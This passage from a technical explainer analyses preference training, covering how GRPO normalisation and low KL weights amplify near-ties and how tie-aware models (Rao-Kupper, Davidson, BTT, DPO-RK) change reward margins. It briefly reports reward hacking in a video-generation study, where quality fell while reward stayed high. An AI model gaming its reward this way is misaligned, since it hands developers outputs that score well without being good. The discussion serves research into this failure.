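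Repeated rounds of training strengthened the formatting habits. Zhang and colleagues started with a model that used much less formatting and compared one round of DPO on all the prompts with three rounds on a third of the prompts each, sampling fresh outputs for every round. The single round and the first of the three produced similar amounts of formatting, but the later rounds produced much more. The researchers attribute this increase to the policy continuing to explore outputs that the reward model favours.

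Replacing the reference policy after each round was probably another cause, because the KL penalty then measured distance from a model that already had part of the habit. If each round reached its optimum, a reward bonus of 0.2 would multiply the odds of the habit by $7.4^3$, or about 410, over three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$. One round with a third of the KL weight would have the same effect.

### Dividing by the spread of rewards

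GRPO can amplify a near-tie even when $\beta$ is large. Suppose four outputs to a prompt get rewards of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.50, and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.007. This gives advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, which determine how strongly training lowers or raises each output's probability. Rewards of 0, 5, 5 and 10 would give the same advantages.

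If the KL penalty is a separate term, dividing a prompt's rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect on the optimal policy for that prompt as multiplying $\beta$ by the standard deviation. In this example, that effectively lowers $\beta$ from 0.1 to about 0.0007, so a reward margin of 0.01 would multiply the odds of the higher-reward response by over a million instead of by 1.1. Clipping and a limited number of training steps keep real policies far from that optimum, and the spread of rewards changes as the policy does, but the calculation shows how much of the KL penalty's protection the division can remove.

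Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified a version of this problem in training on maths problems, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are almost always or almost never answered correctly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, makes the stronger claim that nearly unanimous groups get the most emphasis and evenly split ones hardly any.

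That claim is too strong when rewards are either 0 or 1. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO's update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.33 for a group with seven correct answers out of eight and 0.5 for an even split. The nearly unanimous group therefore gets an update about 66% as large as the evenly split group's, other things being equal. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the figure would be 44%.

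Rewards of 0 and 1 also limit how much training can amplify a small difference in reward. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is either zero, in which case no output has an advantage, or at least 0.33. Two correct proofs both get a reward of 1, so training doesn't favour either one. A learned reward model rarely gives two different outputs exactly the same score, so the standard deviation can be tiny without being zero. Dividing by it can then produce a full-sized update from two equally good answers about candle wax.

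Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a fix, Dr. GRPO, that removes both the division by the standard deviation and the division by output length. In their experiments, it kept accuracy about the same, stopped outputs from growing continually longer, and made wrong answers much shorter. Since they removed both divisions together, these results don't show what removing the division by the standard deviation does on its own. The changes in length probably come mostly from removing the division by length.

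Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained an image model against two learned reward models that often gave nearly equal scores to images for the same prompt. With one, the reward kept rising while image quality collapsed at around step 160, with severely oversaturated colours. With the other, images drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style. They call the cause an "illusory advantage", meaning that normalisation turns negligible differences in score into large updates. Quality collapsed faster with the reward model whose scores were more tightly clustered, which fits their explanation, but two reward models are too few to establish it.

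They replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in its group that it beat. To separate the effect of this change from that of a better reward model, they also computed win rates from the scores of the reward model that had caused the dark drift. That alone reduced the drift substantially, but it raised their main benchmark score only from 63.6 to 64.3, whereas a model that compared images directly reached 69.5.

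It's unclear why win rates helped, but limiting extreme scores may have contributed more than removing illusory differences. An image that leads by 0.001 still wins, so converting scores to win rates doesn't make a nearly tied group count for less. The conversion does limit outliers. In a group of eight, one unusual image can get an advantage of up to 2.6 from raw scores, but at most about 1.5 from win rates based on a strict ranking.

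Dividing by the spread causes a different distortion when the reward depends on chance. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) examines models that predict random events, and finds that GRPO pushes them towards overconfidence. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time, and a group contains two predictions, 85% and 95%, each rewarded with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The 95% prediction scores 0.11 higher when the event happens and 1.10 lower when it doesn't, so the 85% prediction does slightly better on average. Division by the spread makes these two gaps the same size. The rare large loss then no longer offsets the frequent small gains, and training favours the 95% prediction. The paper's analysis finds that GRPO without the division stays approximately unbiased.

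*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for keeping the division because it works as an adaptive step size that varies by prompt. Taking a larger step when rewards differ only slightly is useful if that gap reflects a small but real difference in quality, but if the gap is noise, the model only learns the noise faster.

A developer could instead leave out prompts whose outputs have nearly equal rewards. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) did this in *RAGEN-2* for models that take several steps to complete a task, such as navigating a website. They sorted prompts by reward variance and found that low-variance prompts carried little useful signal, while the KL and entropy terms were equally strong on every prompt. Training only on the high-variance prompts improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. In preference training, such a filter would remove many near-ties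 from the policy's updates, but a bonus for lists would still affect prompts where the outputs also differ in quality.

### Why noise can average out and habits still form

If small errors grow this much, one might expect noisy labels to ruin preference training. They often don't. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the benefit of training depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, and on how far the policy may move from the reference, measured by the KL divergence $K$. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

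$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The formula resembles the statistical result that the best of $m$ independent draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different outputs. The formula also implies that the KL divergence $K$ should grow only with $\log M$, so ten times as much data justifies increasing $K$ by about 2.3. Going further risks optimising errors in the reward model.

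To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of the true reward and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In the noisy version, they drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The gain still followed the predicted curve. For the smallest reward model under best-of-$n$ selection, the curve explained 95% of the variation, compared with 99% without noise. Aouad and colleagues suggest that more data is needed before this much noise averages out cleanly. When Wang, Li and colleagues reversed 10% of their image comparisons at random, the benchmark result also fell only slightly, from 69.5 to 67.9.

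In both experiments the errors were independent, so errors on different pairs didn't share a direction. A label drawn from Bradley-Terry probabilities is most likely to be wrong when two outputs are nearly equal, but it is still right more often than not. If raters all leaned towards lists, their labels would keep pushing the reward the same way however large $M$ became. The close fit is in the shape of the curve, so noise could still do harm at a given amount of data.

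Aouad and colleagues measured average true reward, which can't detect a habit that leaves quality unchanged. If lists and paragraphs are equally good, a policy that writes only lists earns the same true reward as one that mixes them. The measured gain could therefore follow the predicted curve exactly even if every answer became a numbered list.

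## Models that give ties a probability

A tie button keeps random choices out of a preference dataset, but it also adds a third label, to which Bradley-Terry assigns no probability. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces the solutions back to Glenn and David, who in 1960 added a threshold for ties to a related model based on the normal distribution. The models of Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) later became standard. Both keep the hidden rewards and add a tie parameter, $\nu$, which sets how often raters call equally good outputs a tie.

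### Ties from a limit on perception

Bradley-Terry can be read as a model of perception in which the rater perceives the true reward margin $\Delta$ plus a random error, and picks the first output if the total is above zero. If the error follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails, the first output wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$.

Rao and Kupper changed the rule for choosing. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* explains, they reasoned that some judges' senses are too blunt to detect a small difference. In their model the rater names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold $\alpha$ in one direction or the other, and otherwise declares a tie. With $\nu = e^{\alpha}$, this gives

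$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\Delta - \alpha), \qquad P(y_2 \succ y_1) = \sigma(-\Delta - \alpha)$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2 - 1)\,\sigma(\Delta - \alpha)\,\sigma(-\Delta - \alpha)$$

The tie probability is one minus the sum of the other two probabilities. At $\nu = 1$ the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Two equally good outputs tie with probability $(\nu - 1)/(\nu + 1)$, which is a half at $\nu = 3$ and two thirds at $\nu = 5$.

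### Ties from a rule about ratios

Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, under which the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on what else is available. If customers choose coffee over tea two to one, adding juice to the menu should take customers from both and leave the ratio at two to one. Likewise, adding a tie button should leave the ratio of wins to losses at $e^{\Delta}$, as in Bradley-Terry.

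The Rao-Kupper model does not follow this rule. With a margin of 1 and $\nu = 3$, the better output wins 4.4 times as often as it loses, compared with 2.7 times under Bradley-Terry. The threshold removes a larger share of the weaker output's wins than of the stronger output's, because most of the weaker output's wins are narrow.

The axiom doesn't determine how often ties occur, so Davidson added a second rule: the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. In the notation of *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, the result is

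$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{D}, \qquad P(y_2 \succ y_1) = \frac{e^{-\Delta}}{D}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}}{D}$$

where $D = 1 + e^{-\Delta} + 2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}$. Here $\nu = 0$ gives Bradley-Terry, and equally good outputs tie with probability $\nu/(1+\nu)$, so $\nu = 1$ makes them tie half the time. Some works, such as *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, leave out the factor of 2, so the same value of $\nu$ can mean different things in different papers.

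The table compares the models at settings where equally good outputs tie half the time. The figures are rounded.

| Reward margin | Bradley-Terry: win / loss | Rao-Kupper, ν = 3: win / tie / loss | Davidson, ν = 1: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 73% / 27% | 48% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 2 | 88% / 12% | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |
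| 4 | 98% / 2% | 95% / 5% / 1% | 78% / 21% / 1% |

A reward margin of 2 therefore means something different in each column. This matters later, because policy training takes the margin at face value.

### How a tie changes the margin

When a rater declares a tie, the loss is $-\log P(\text{tie})$. For Rao-Kupper, its slope with respect to the margin is

$$\sigma(\alpha + \Delta) - \sigma(\alpha - \Delta)$$

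The slope is zero when the margin is zero, positive when the first output scores higher, and negative when the second does. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so a tie always pulls the margin towards zero. At a margin of 1 with $\nu = 3$, the pull has strength 0.37. Davidson's model pulls in the same direction, but with a strength of only 0.12 at that margin. Its pull stays below 0.5, while Rao-Kupper's approaches 1 as the margin grows.

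The half-win rule that Christiano and colleagues used with Bradley-Terry produces a similar pull, with a strength of $\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}$, or 0.23 at a margin of 1. So Bradley-Terry can use the information in a tie without a tie-aware extension.

The tie parameter also changes how much a win counts. Under Rao-Kupper, a win raises the margin with strength $\sigma(\alpha - \Delta)$, which is 0.75 for two outputs that currently score the same, compared with 0.5 under Bradley-Terry. The extra weight is justified if the rater considered declaring a tie and decided against it, but not if the rater never uses the tie button.

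### An example with twenty votes

Suppose 20 raters compare the same two outputs. Six prefer the first, four prefer the second, and ten declare a tie. The best-fitting margin depends on how the developer handles the ties. The last column shows how much an optimally trained policy would then multiply the odds of the first output.

| Treatment of the ten ties | Fitted margin | Odds multiplied by, at β = 0.1 |
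|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, split evenly (11 to 9) | 0.20 | 7.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, dropped (6 to 4) | 0.41 | 58 |
| Bradley-Terry, forced and falling 7 to 3 (13 to 7) | 0.62 | 490 |
| Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | 0.27 | 14 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.40 | 55 |

The Bradley-Terry margins are the logarithms of 11/9, 6/4 and 13/7. For Rao-Kupper, each win contributes a factor of $\sigma(\Delta - \alpha)$ to the likelihood, each loss contributes $\sigma(-\Delta - \alpha)$, and each tie contributes both. The first factor therefore appears 16 times and the second 14 times, and the likelihood peaks where

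$$16\,\sigma(\alpha - \Delta) = 14\,\sigma(\alpha + \Delta)$$

Substituting $u = e^{\Delta}$ and $\nu = 3$ gives $7u^2 - 3u - 8 = 0$. The positive solution is $u \approx 1.305$, so the margin is $\Delta = \ln u \approx 0.27$.

In Davidson's model with $\nu = 1$, the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss are $\sigma(\Delta/2)^2$, $2\sigma(\Delta/2)\sigma(-\Delta/2)$ and $\sigma(-\Delta/2)^2$. These are the chances of two heads, one of each, and two tails in two tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(\Delta/2)$. Twenty votes then correspond to 40 tosses with 22 heads and 18 tails, so $\Delta/2 = \log(22/18)$ and the margin is 0.40.

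That is exactly twice the margin from splitting the ties evenly, and the same relation holds for whole datasets. At $\nu = 1$, Davidson's loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with each tie counted as half a win, except that every reward is twice as large. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), Davidson's model also ranks items as a league table would, with two points for a win and one for a tie, when every item faces every other equally often.

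*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) compared Davidson's model with three simple rules for ties: counting a tie as a win for both sides, counting it as half a win for each, or ignoring it. Davidson's model performed poorly, which the paper calls unexpected for a model designed to handle ties. The task was ranking machine-learning algorithms, so the result may not carry over to reward models.

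Tie labels remove luck from the example. If the ten undecided raters had to choose and tossed coins, their choices would split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. About one time in six, their choices would overturn the 6–4 lead and give the second output the higher reward. For two equally good outputs that tie half the time, recording the ties and splitting them evenly halves the variance of the Bradley-Terry margin. With 20 votes, the standard error falls from 0.45 to 0.32.

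The 6–4 lead remains, whether it reflects real quality, chance, or two raters who always pick the numbered list. Both tie-aware models turn it into a larger margin than splitting ties evenly does. Under Rao-Kupper, the margin also grows with $\nu$. The same 20 votes give a margin of 0.20 at $\nu = 2$, 0.39 at $\nu = 5$ and 0.69 at $\nu = 10$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would multiply the odds by about 7, 52 and 1,000. Raising $\nu$ therefore acts much like lowering the KL weight. A developer who switches from splitting ties evenly to a tie-aware model without adjusting $\beta$ may get a policy that amplifies small preferences more.

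### The theorem behind BTT

In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu and colleagues applied the Rao-Kupper model to reward models, calling it BTT (Bradley-Terry with ties) and writing the tie parameter as $\theta$. Their main theoretical result concerns datasets that contain no ties.

They assume that raters would follow the Rao-Kupper model if they could declare ties, and that raters who must choose break each tie with a fair coin. The first output then wins a share of the labels equal to its probability of winning outright plus half the probability of a tie. With unlimited labels and a flexible enough network, a Bradley-Terry fit reproduces that share exactly. Converting the share back into a margin gives

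$$\Delta_{\text{BT}} = \Delta + \log \frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)\,e^{-\Delta}}{(1+\nu^2) + 2\nu\, e^{-\Delta}}$$

The logarithm always has the opposite sign to the true margin $\Delta$, so forced choice makes outputs look closer in quality than they are. Its size never exceeds $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$, which is 0.51 at $\nu = 3$ and 0.96 at $\nu = 5$. At $\nu = 5$, Bradley-Terry estimates a true margin of 1 as 0.58 and a true margin of 3 as 2.15. Small margins are multiplied by a constant factor of $4\nu/(1+\nu)^2$, which is 0.75 at $\nu = 3$. In the example with twenty votes, multiplying the Rao-Kupper margin of 0.27 by 0.75 gives 0.20, which matches the margin from splitting the ties evenly.

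If the theorem's assumptions hold, forced choice reduces amplification as a side effect. At $\beta = 0.1$, a true margin of 1 would multiply the odds of the better output by 22,000, while the measured margin of 0.58 multiplies them by about 340. Correcting the bias removes this effect. Liu and colleagues reasonably want to measure preference strength accurately, because forced choice also weakens differences that matter. But the correction is meant to make measured margins larger, so someone who wants to stop small preferences from turning into habits should be wary of it.

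Raising $\beta$ would offset only part of the increase. At $\nu = 5$, undoing the bias raises a measured margin of 0.2 by 80%, to 0.36, and a measured margin of 3 by 30%, to 3.9, so near-ties gain influence relative to clear wins.

The assumption that raters break ties evenly matters even more. Suppose two outputs are equally good, $\nu = 5$, and raters break 60% of their ties in favour of the numbered list. Lists then win about 57% of the labels, and Bradley-Terry gives them a margin of 0.27. The theorem's formula treats this margin as an understated difference in quality, and correcting for the supposed bias raises it to 0.48. Forced-choice data alone can't distinguish biased tie-breaking from a real difference in quality.

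### The correction

Liu and colleagues propose an algorithm for datasets without ties. At each training step, it treats the network's current margin as the biased one and solves the formula for the true margin that would have produced it. It then uses this larger margin in the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

As written, the algorithm would shrink the network's margins at its optimum, although it is meant to enlarge them to recover the true ones. In the earlier example, a true margin of 1 shows up as 0.58 in forced choices. With enough labels, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the margin inside it equals 0.58. The algorithm puts the enlarged margin there, so the network's own margin settles at about 0.33. To recover the true margin, the algorithm would have to shrink the network's margin with the formula before putting it into the loss. The network's margin would then have to reach 1 to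 fit the labels.

Whichever way the substitution goes, it never changes a margin's sign, so a perfectly fitted reward model would rank every pair the same way with or without it. Any improvement in accuracy would have to come from how the correction affects a network with limited capacity, data and training time.

### What the BTT experiments show

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues generated a random reward function, labelled pairs according to the Rao-Kupper model, and trained two copies of the same network, one with BTT and one with Bradley-Terry. For the Bradley-Terry network, they assigned each tied pair a random winner. Its average error in the margin was larger than the BTT network's by 0.021 at $\nu = 2$, 0.024 at $\nu = 5$ and 0.035 at $\nu = 10$. This trend matches the theory, but the test favours BTT because the simulated raters followed exactly the model that BTT assumes.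 The differences are also small compared with the theoretical limit on the bias, which is 1.6 at $\nu = 10$.

The second experiment tested the correction with DPO on HH-RLHF, which has no ties. It used Pythia-160M, a very small language model, and measured how often the model ranked held-out pairs as the human raters had.

| Tie parameter | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ν = 1 (ordinary DPO) | 53.3% |
| ν = 2 | 55.8% |
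| ν = 5 | 60.4% |
| ν = 10 | 59.6% |

All these accuracies match multiples of 1/240 to four decimal places, which suggests that the test set had only 240 pairs. If so, the best setting ranked 17 more pairs correctly than ordinary DPO. That difference is about one and a half standard errors if the two models' mistakes were independent, so it could easily be chance.

They then trained the larger Pythia-2.8B at $\nu = 5$ only and compared its answers with those of an ordinary DPO model. Two language models served as judges. Llama 3 70B preferred the corrected model's answers 55.8% of the time and Qwen2 72B 53.7%, excluding pairs that the judges called ties or refused to evaluate. The advantage is modest and, because of how the algorithm works, weak evidence for the theorem.

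The third experiment used tie labels, but from language models instead of people. Llama and Qwen answered yes or no to whether the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama labelled 847 pairs as ties (about 0.5% of the dataset) and Qwen labelled 3,553 (about 2.2%). Both shares are far below the share of draws among Chatbot Arena's votes. The datasets differ in many ways, but a yes-or-no question about equality probably misses many pairs that people would struggle to rank.

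The dataset has so few ties that training a tie-aware version of DPO on all of it would barely differ from training ordinary DPO. Liu and colleagues therefore built smaller training sets with varying proportions of ties and compared the two methods. The tie-aware version's win rate rose with the proportion of ties and was well above 50% when every pair was a tie.

The result for all ties follows from where training starts. DPO measures its margins relative to the reference policy, and training normally starts from that policy, so every margin starts at zero. A tie produces no gradient at a margin of zero, so the tie-aware version should have stayed unchanged, while ordinary DPO trained on labels that were close to noise. The comparison suggests that no training is better than training on forced choices between near-ties. That supports the worry about rater noise, but it doesn't show that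 a model can learn anything useful from ties.

The mixed training sets are more informative. When Llama labelled the ties and Qwen judged the answers, the tie-aware version won more than half the time once ties made up over 20% of the data. It did slightly worse when Qwen labelled and Llama judged, perhaps because Qwen labelled too many pairs as ties. Liu and colleagues say their main limitation is the lack of human-labelled ties.

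### Ties labelled by people

Video researchers have since used BTT with human labels. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of AI-generated videos on visual quality, motion quality and how well they matched the prompt. For each criterion, the annotators could pick either video or declare a tie. The researchers then trained one reward model with Bradley-Terry and one with BTT, keeping all other settings the same.

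On held-out data, the Bradley-Terry model gave sizeable margins to many pairs of videos that annotators had called tied. The BTT model's margins for such pairs clustered near zero, while its margins for clear wins and losses stayed large. This shows that a network can learn to recognise ties it hasn't seen. The improvement may come from the extra training data rather than the Rao-Kupper formula, because the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss cannot use ties. Comparing BTT with a Bradley-Terry model that counts each tie as half a win would separate the two effects.

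Liu, Liu and colleagues warn that, even with tie labels, their reward model remains open to reward hacking, where a policy finds outputs that score well without being good. People saw video quality drop markedly while the reward stayed high. The researchers suggest adding uncertainty estimates as one remedy.

Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoliReward* against training BTT on every kind of tie. Their annotators marked each video as passing or failing on a criterion such as whether people's bodies looked deformed. Two passing videos may be equally good on that criterion, but two failing videos may still differ greatly, as may two answers voted "both are bad". They therefore used only ties between passing videos, and counted each tie as half a win in a Bradley-Terry loss.

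Adding these ties hardly changed the reward model's accuracy, which was 78.3% with them and 77.6% without. The effect was larger on a video model trained with GRPO, whose score on a benchmark of how realistic people look rose from 0.869 to 0.900 and whose motion-quality score rose from 0.17 to 0.33. Lian and colleagues found that the reward model trained with ties gave less extreme advantages to the top-ranked videos in each group, which they think kept the policy from optimizing for outliers. This change doesn't show up in accuracy, which depends only on which output scores higher. This is one comparison on one video model, but it suggests that ties can reduce amplification without a tie-aware likelihood.

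### One tie parameter for everyone

Liu, Liu and colleagues fixed the tie parameter $\nu$ at 5.0 for all annotators, prompts and criteria, and *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same value for a more recent video reward model. At that setting, a rater comparing two equally good outputs should declare a tie two thirds of the time. Real raters vary, and tie rates of 80% and 20% in such cases correspond to $\nu = 9$ and $\nu = 1.5$.

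If each rater had a separate parameter, a win from the cautious rater would move a margin of zero with strength 0.9, and a win from the decisive rater would move it with strength 0.6. With a shared $\nu = 3$, both have strength 0.75, which overweights the decisive rater's wins. The decisive rater also supplies more of the wins.

The error is greatest when raters never use the tie button, as many people do in taste tests. Suppose the ten undecided raters in the example had a tie button but named a winner anyway, and their choices split 7 to 3. Bradley-Terry would fit a margin of 0.62 to the resulting 13–7 total. Rao-Kupper with $\nu = 3$ would fit 1.15, because its formula assumes that everyone who named a winner had considered a tie and rejected it.

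Estimating $\nu$ from the data instead of fixing it solves this problem. If there are no ties, the estimate falls to 1 and Rao-Kupper becomes Bradley-Terry. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) treats the threshold in both models as a parameter to optimise. For the original 6–4–10 votes, the fitted values are about 3.06 for Rao-Kupper and 1.02 for Davidson, and the fixed values in the example were close to these.

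Tie rates also vary between prompts. In Tang and colleagues' study of Chatbot Arena, draws were more common on easy and objective prompts. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) describes a network that takes a prompt as input and predicts each chatbot's strength on it and a Rao-Kupper tie coefficient for that prompt. It also treats "both bad" votes separately from other ties, using an imaginary bad chatbot with a strength of zero as a fixed reference. "Both bad" becomes more likely when both real chatbots have low strengths. The paper ranks whole chatbots, but a reward model could predict a tie coefficient in the same way. In a different setting, *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* fits a separate tie intensity for each feature on which it compares items.

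That flexibility would weaken the pull of ties on the margin towards zero. If 100 raters declare a tie, six prefer the first output and four prefer the second, Rao-Kupper with $\nu$ fixed at 3 fits a margin of 0.04. If $\nu$ can adapt to this one prompt, the ties raise $\nu$ instead and the margin is 0.21. In Davidson's model with an adaptable $\nu$, the margin stays at 0.41 however many raters declare a tie, because the ratio of wins to losses is still 6 to 4. A fixed $\nu$ fits poorly for raters and prompts that differ from the average, but a fully flexible one can account for the ties without bringing the two rewards closer together.

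## Tied pairs in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no reward model between the labels and the policy, so a label on a near-tie changes the model's behaviour directly. Developers usually exclude such pairs from the data. Llama 3's developers dropped weak preferences. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* reports that Qwen2's developers sampled several outputs per prompt and paired the one their reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. The paper argues that excluding ties wastes judgements that were expensive to collect. Its experiments also suggest that a policy trained without ties still develops strong preferences between tied outputs, which is a worse problem.

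### Ties the policy never saw

The researchers sampled 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence from BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual language model, and scored them with BLEURT, a neural network that rates a translation by comparing it with a human one. They treated the highest- and lowest-scoring translations of each sentence as a clear pair, and the two non-identical translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. They then trained a policy with DPO on the clear pairs alone and computed its reward margins on new sentences, which supplied 3,980 pairs of each kind.

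In DPO, the reward margin measures how far training has moved the odds between two outputs:

$$\Delta = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy's preferences were as strong on tied pairs as on clear pairs. The standard deviation of the margins was 13.2 on tied pairs and 12.0 on clear pairs. Under Bradley-Terry, a margin of 13 means near certainty, and the policy gave most tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1. The margins on tied pairs averaged only 0.7 because large positive and negative values cancelled out.

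The DPO loss on a pair with a clear preference always falls as the margin widens, and a dataset without ties has no examples that reward a small margin. The policy therefore learns to respond strongly to differences in wording, which tied translations also have.

Dividing the margin by $\beta$ gives the change in log-odds. A margin of 13.2 at $\beta = 0.1$ means that training multiplied the odds between two equally rated translations by about $10^{57}$. That policy had also broken down more visibly, producing translations three times as long as the human ones on a separate test set. Their BLEURT score was the highest of any policy in the Chinese–English experiment, but their score on COMET, another automatic metric, was well below the starting model's. The policy trained at $\beta = 1.0$ otherwise worked, so it gives a fairer measure of the effect of discarding ties. Its standard deviation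 on ties was 7.9, and a margin of that size would change the odds by a factor of about 2,700.

### What the ideal policy does with a tie

When a share $p$ of raters prefer $y_1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. For a true tie $p$ is one half, so the factor is 1 and the best margin is zero:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

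When two outputs are equally good, the ideal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them. If the reference policy produces a list and an equally good paragraph in the ratio 80:20, the ideal policy also produces them 80:20, at any $\beta$. A tie therefore preserves any lean the reference policy already had, rather than making the two outputs equally likely.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* proves the corresponding result for Davidson's model. If raters follow that model, the ideal policy multiplies the reference odds by

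$$\left(\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The factor is 1 whenever wins and losses are equal. This also holds for the Rao-Kupper model, since it too predicts equal wins and losses only at a margin of zero.

The result constrains only the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities, so a tie label can't stop both outputs from becoming rare. If the reference policy gives them probabilities of 8% and 2%, a trained policy that gives them 0.8% and 0.2% satisfies the constraint exactly, with the other 99% going to outputs outside the comparison.

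It also assumes that the labels on a tie balance. When each pair has only one label, ordinary DPO widens the margin in whichever direction that label points, so the labels can only balance across pairs, through the shared network. To test how well this works, the researchers added the tied pairs to the DPO training data, so that ties made up half of it, and labelled the translation with the slightly higher BLEURT score as the winner. The margins on the ties barely grew during training, as the theory predicts. The labels had mostly cancelled, which kept the policy closer to the reference. At $\beta = 0.7$, its KL divergence from the reference was 13 with the ties, down from 44 without them.

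The margins on new tied pairs shrank too, but not to zero. At $\beta = 0.1$ their standard deviation was 4.8, compared with 13.2 without ties.

### DPO-RK and DPO-D

The alternative is to add a term for ties to the loss. The researchers replaced Bradley-Terry inside DPO with the two tie-aware models, which produced DPO-RK (Rao-Kupper) and DPO-D (Davidson). A pair with a winner contributes $-\log P(y_w \succ y_l)$ and a tied pair contributes $-\log P(\text{tie})$, both computed from the DPO margin. The tie term is lowest at a margin of zero for each pair, so a single tie label is enough to define the right margin, without other pairs having to cancel a mistake. The researchers assumed that equally good outputs tie half the time, which gives $\nu = 3$ for DPO-RK and $\nu = 1$ for DPO-D, and did not tune either value.

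The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the margins on new sentences.

| Method and training data | Clear pairs, β = 0.1 | Tied pairs, β = 0.1 | Tied pairs, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 0.4 ± 7.9 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 0.2 ± 2.7 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 0.0 ± 1.7 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | 0.0 ± 2.4 |

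Both tie-aware methods bring the margins on tied pairs much closer to zero while keeping a sizeable margin on clear pairs. This is a large improvement in reward units, but the remaining margins on tied pairs still affect behaviour. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.3 multiplies the odds by $e^{13}$, or about 440,000, which is far from preserving them. At $\beta = 1.0$, a margin of 1.7 multiplies them by 5.5.

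So the KL weight matters more here than the choice of loss. Ordinary DPO, trained without ties at $\beta = 1.0$, typically changes the odds between tied translations by a factor of thousands, and DPO-RK at $\beta = 0.1$ by a factor of hundreds of thousands. A developer who adopts a tie-aware loss and lowers $\beta$ at the same time could cause larger shifts between equally good outputs than before.

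DPO-D is also closer to ordinary DPO than it looks from its formula. At $\nu = 1$, Davidson's loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with ties counted as half-wins and every margin halved, which is why its fitted margins are twice as large. In DPO the margin is $\beta$ times a difference in log-ratios, so halving the margin is the same as halving $\beta$, the KL weight. DPO-D with a KL weight of 0.8 is therefore ordinary DPO with a KL weight of 0.4 and each tie counted as half a win for each response, apart from a factor of two in the loss. The experiments compared DPO-D with DPO that had a single winner assigned to every tie. DPO-D's advantage comes from treating ties as ties, and a developer could get the same advantage without Davidson's model.

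### Telling ties from wins

A tie-aware model can also classify a pair by picking the outcome with the highest probability. With $\nu = 3$, Rao-Kupper classifies a pair as tied if the margin is smaller than $\log(7/3)$, about 0.85, in either direction. The researchers applied this rule to the margins of several policies on the same new sentences. Half the pairs were tied, so classifying every pair as a tie would score 50%.

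With margins from DPO trained on clear pairs at $\beta = 0.1$, the rule was right on 60.1% of pairs overall, 87.1% of clear pairs and only 33.1% of ties. With DPO-RK's margins, it was right on 73.1% overall, 74.5% of clear pairs and 71.7% of ties. Accuracy rose on ties but fell on clear pairs, as expected when a policy stops treating every difference as decisive.

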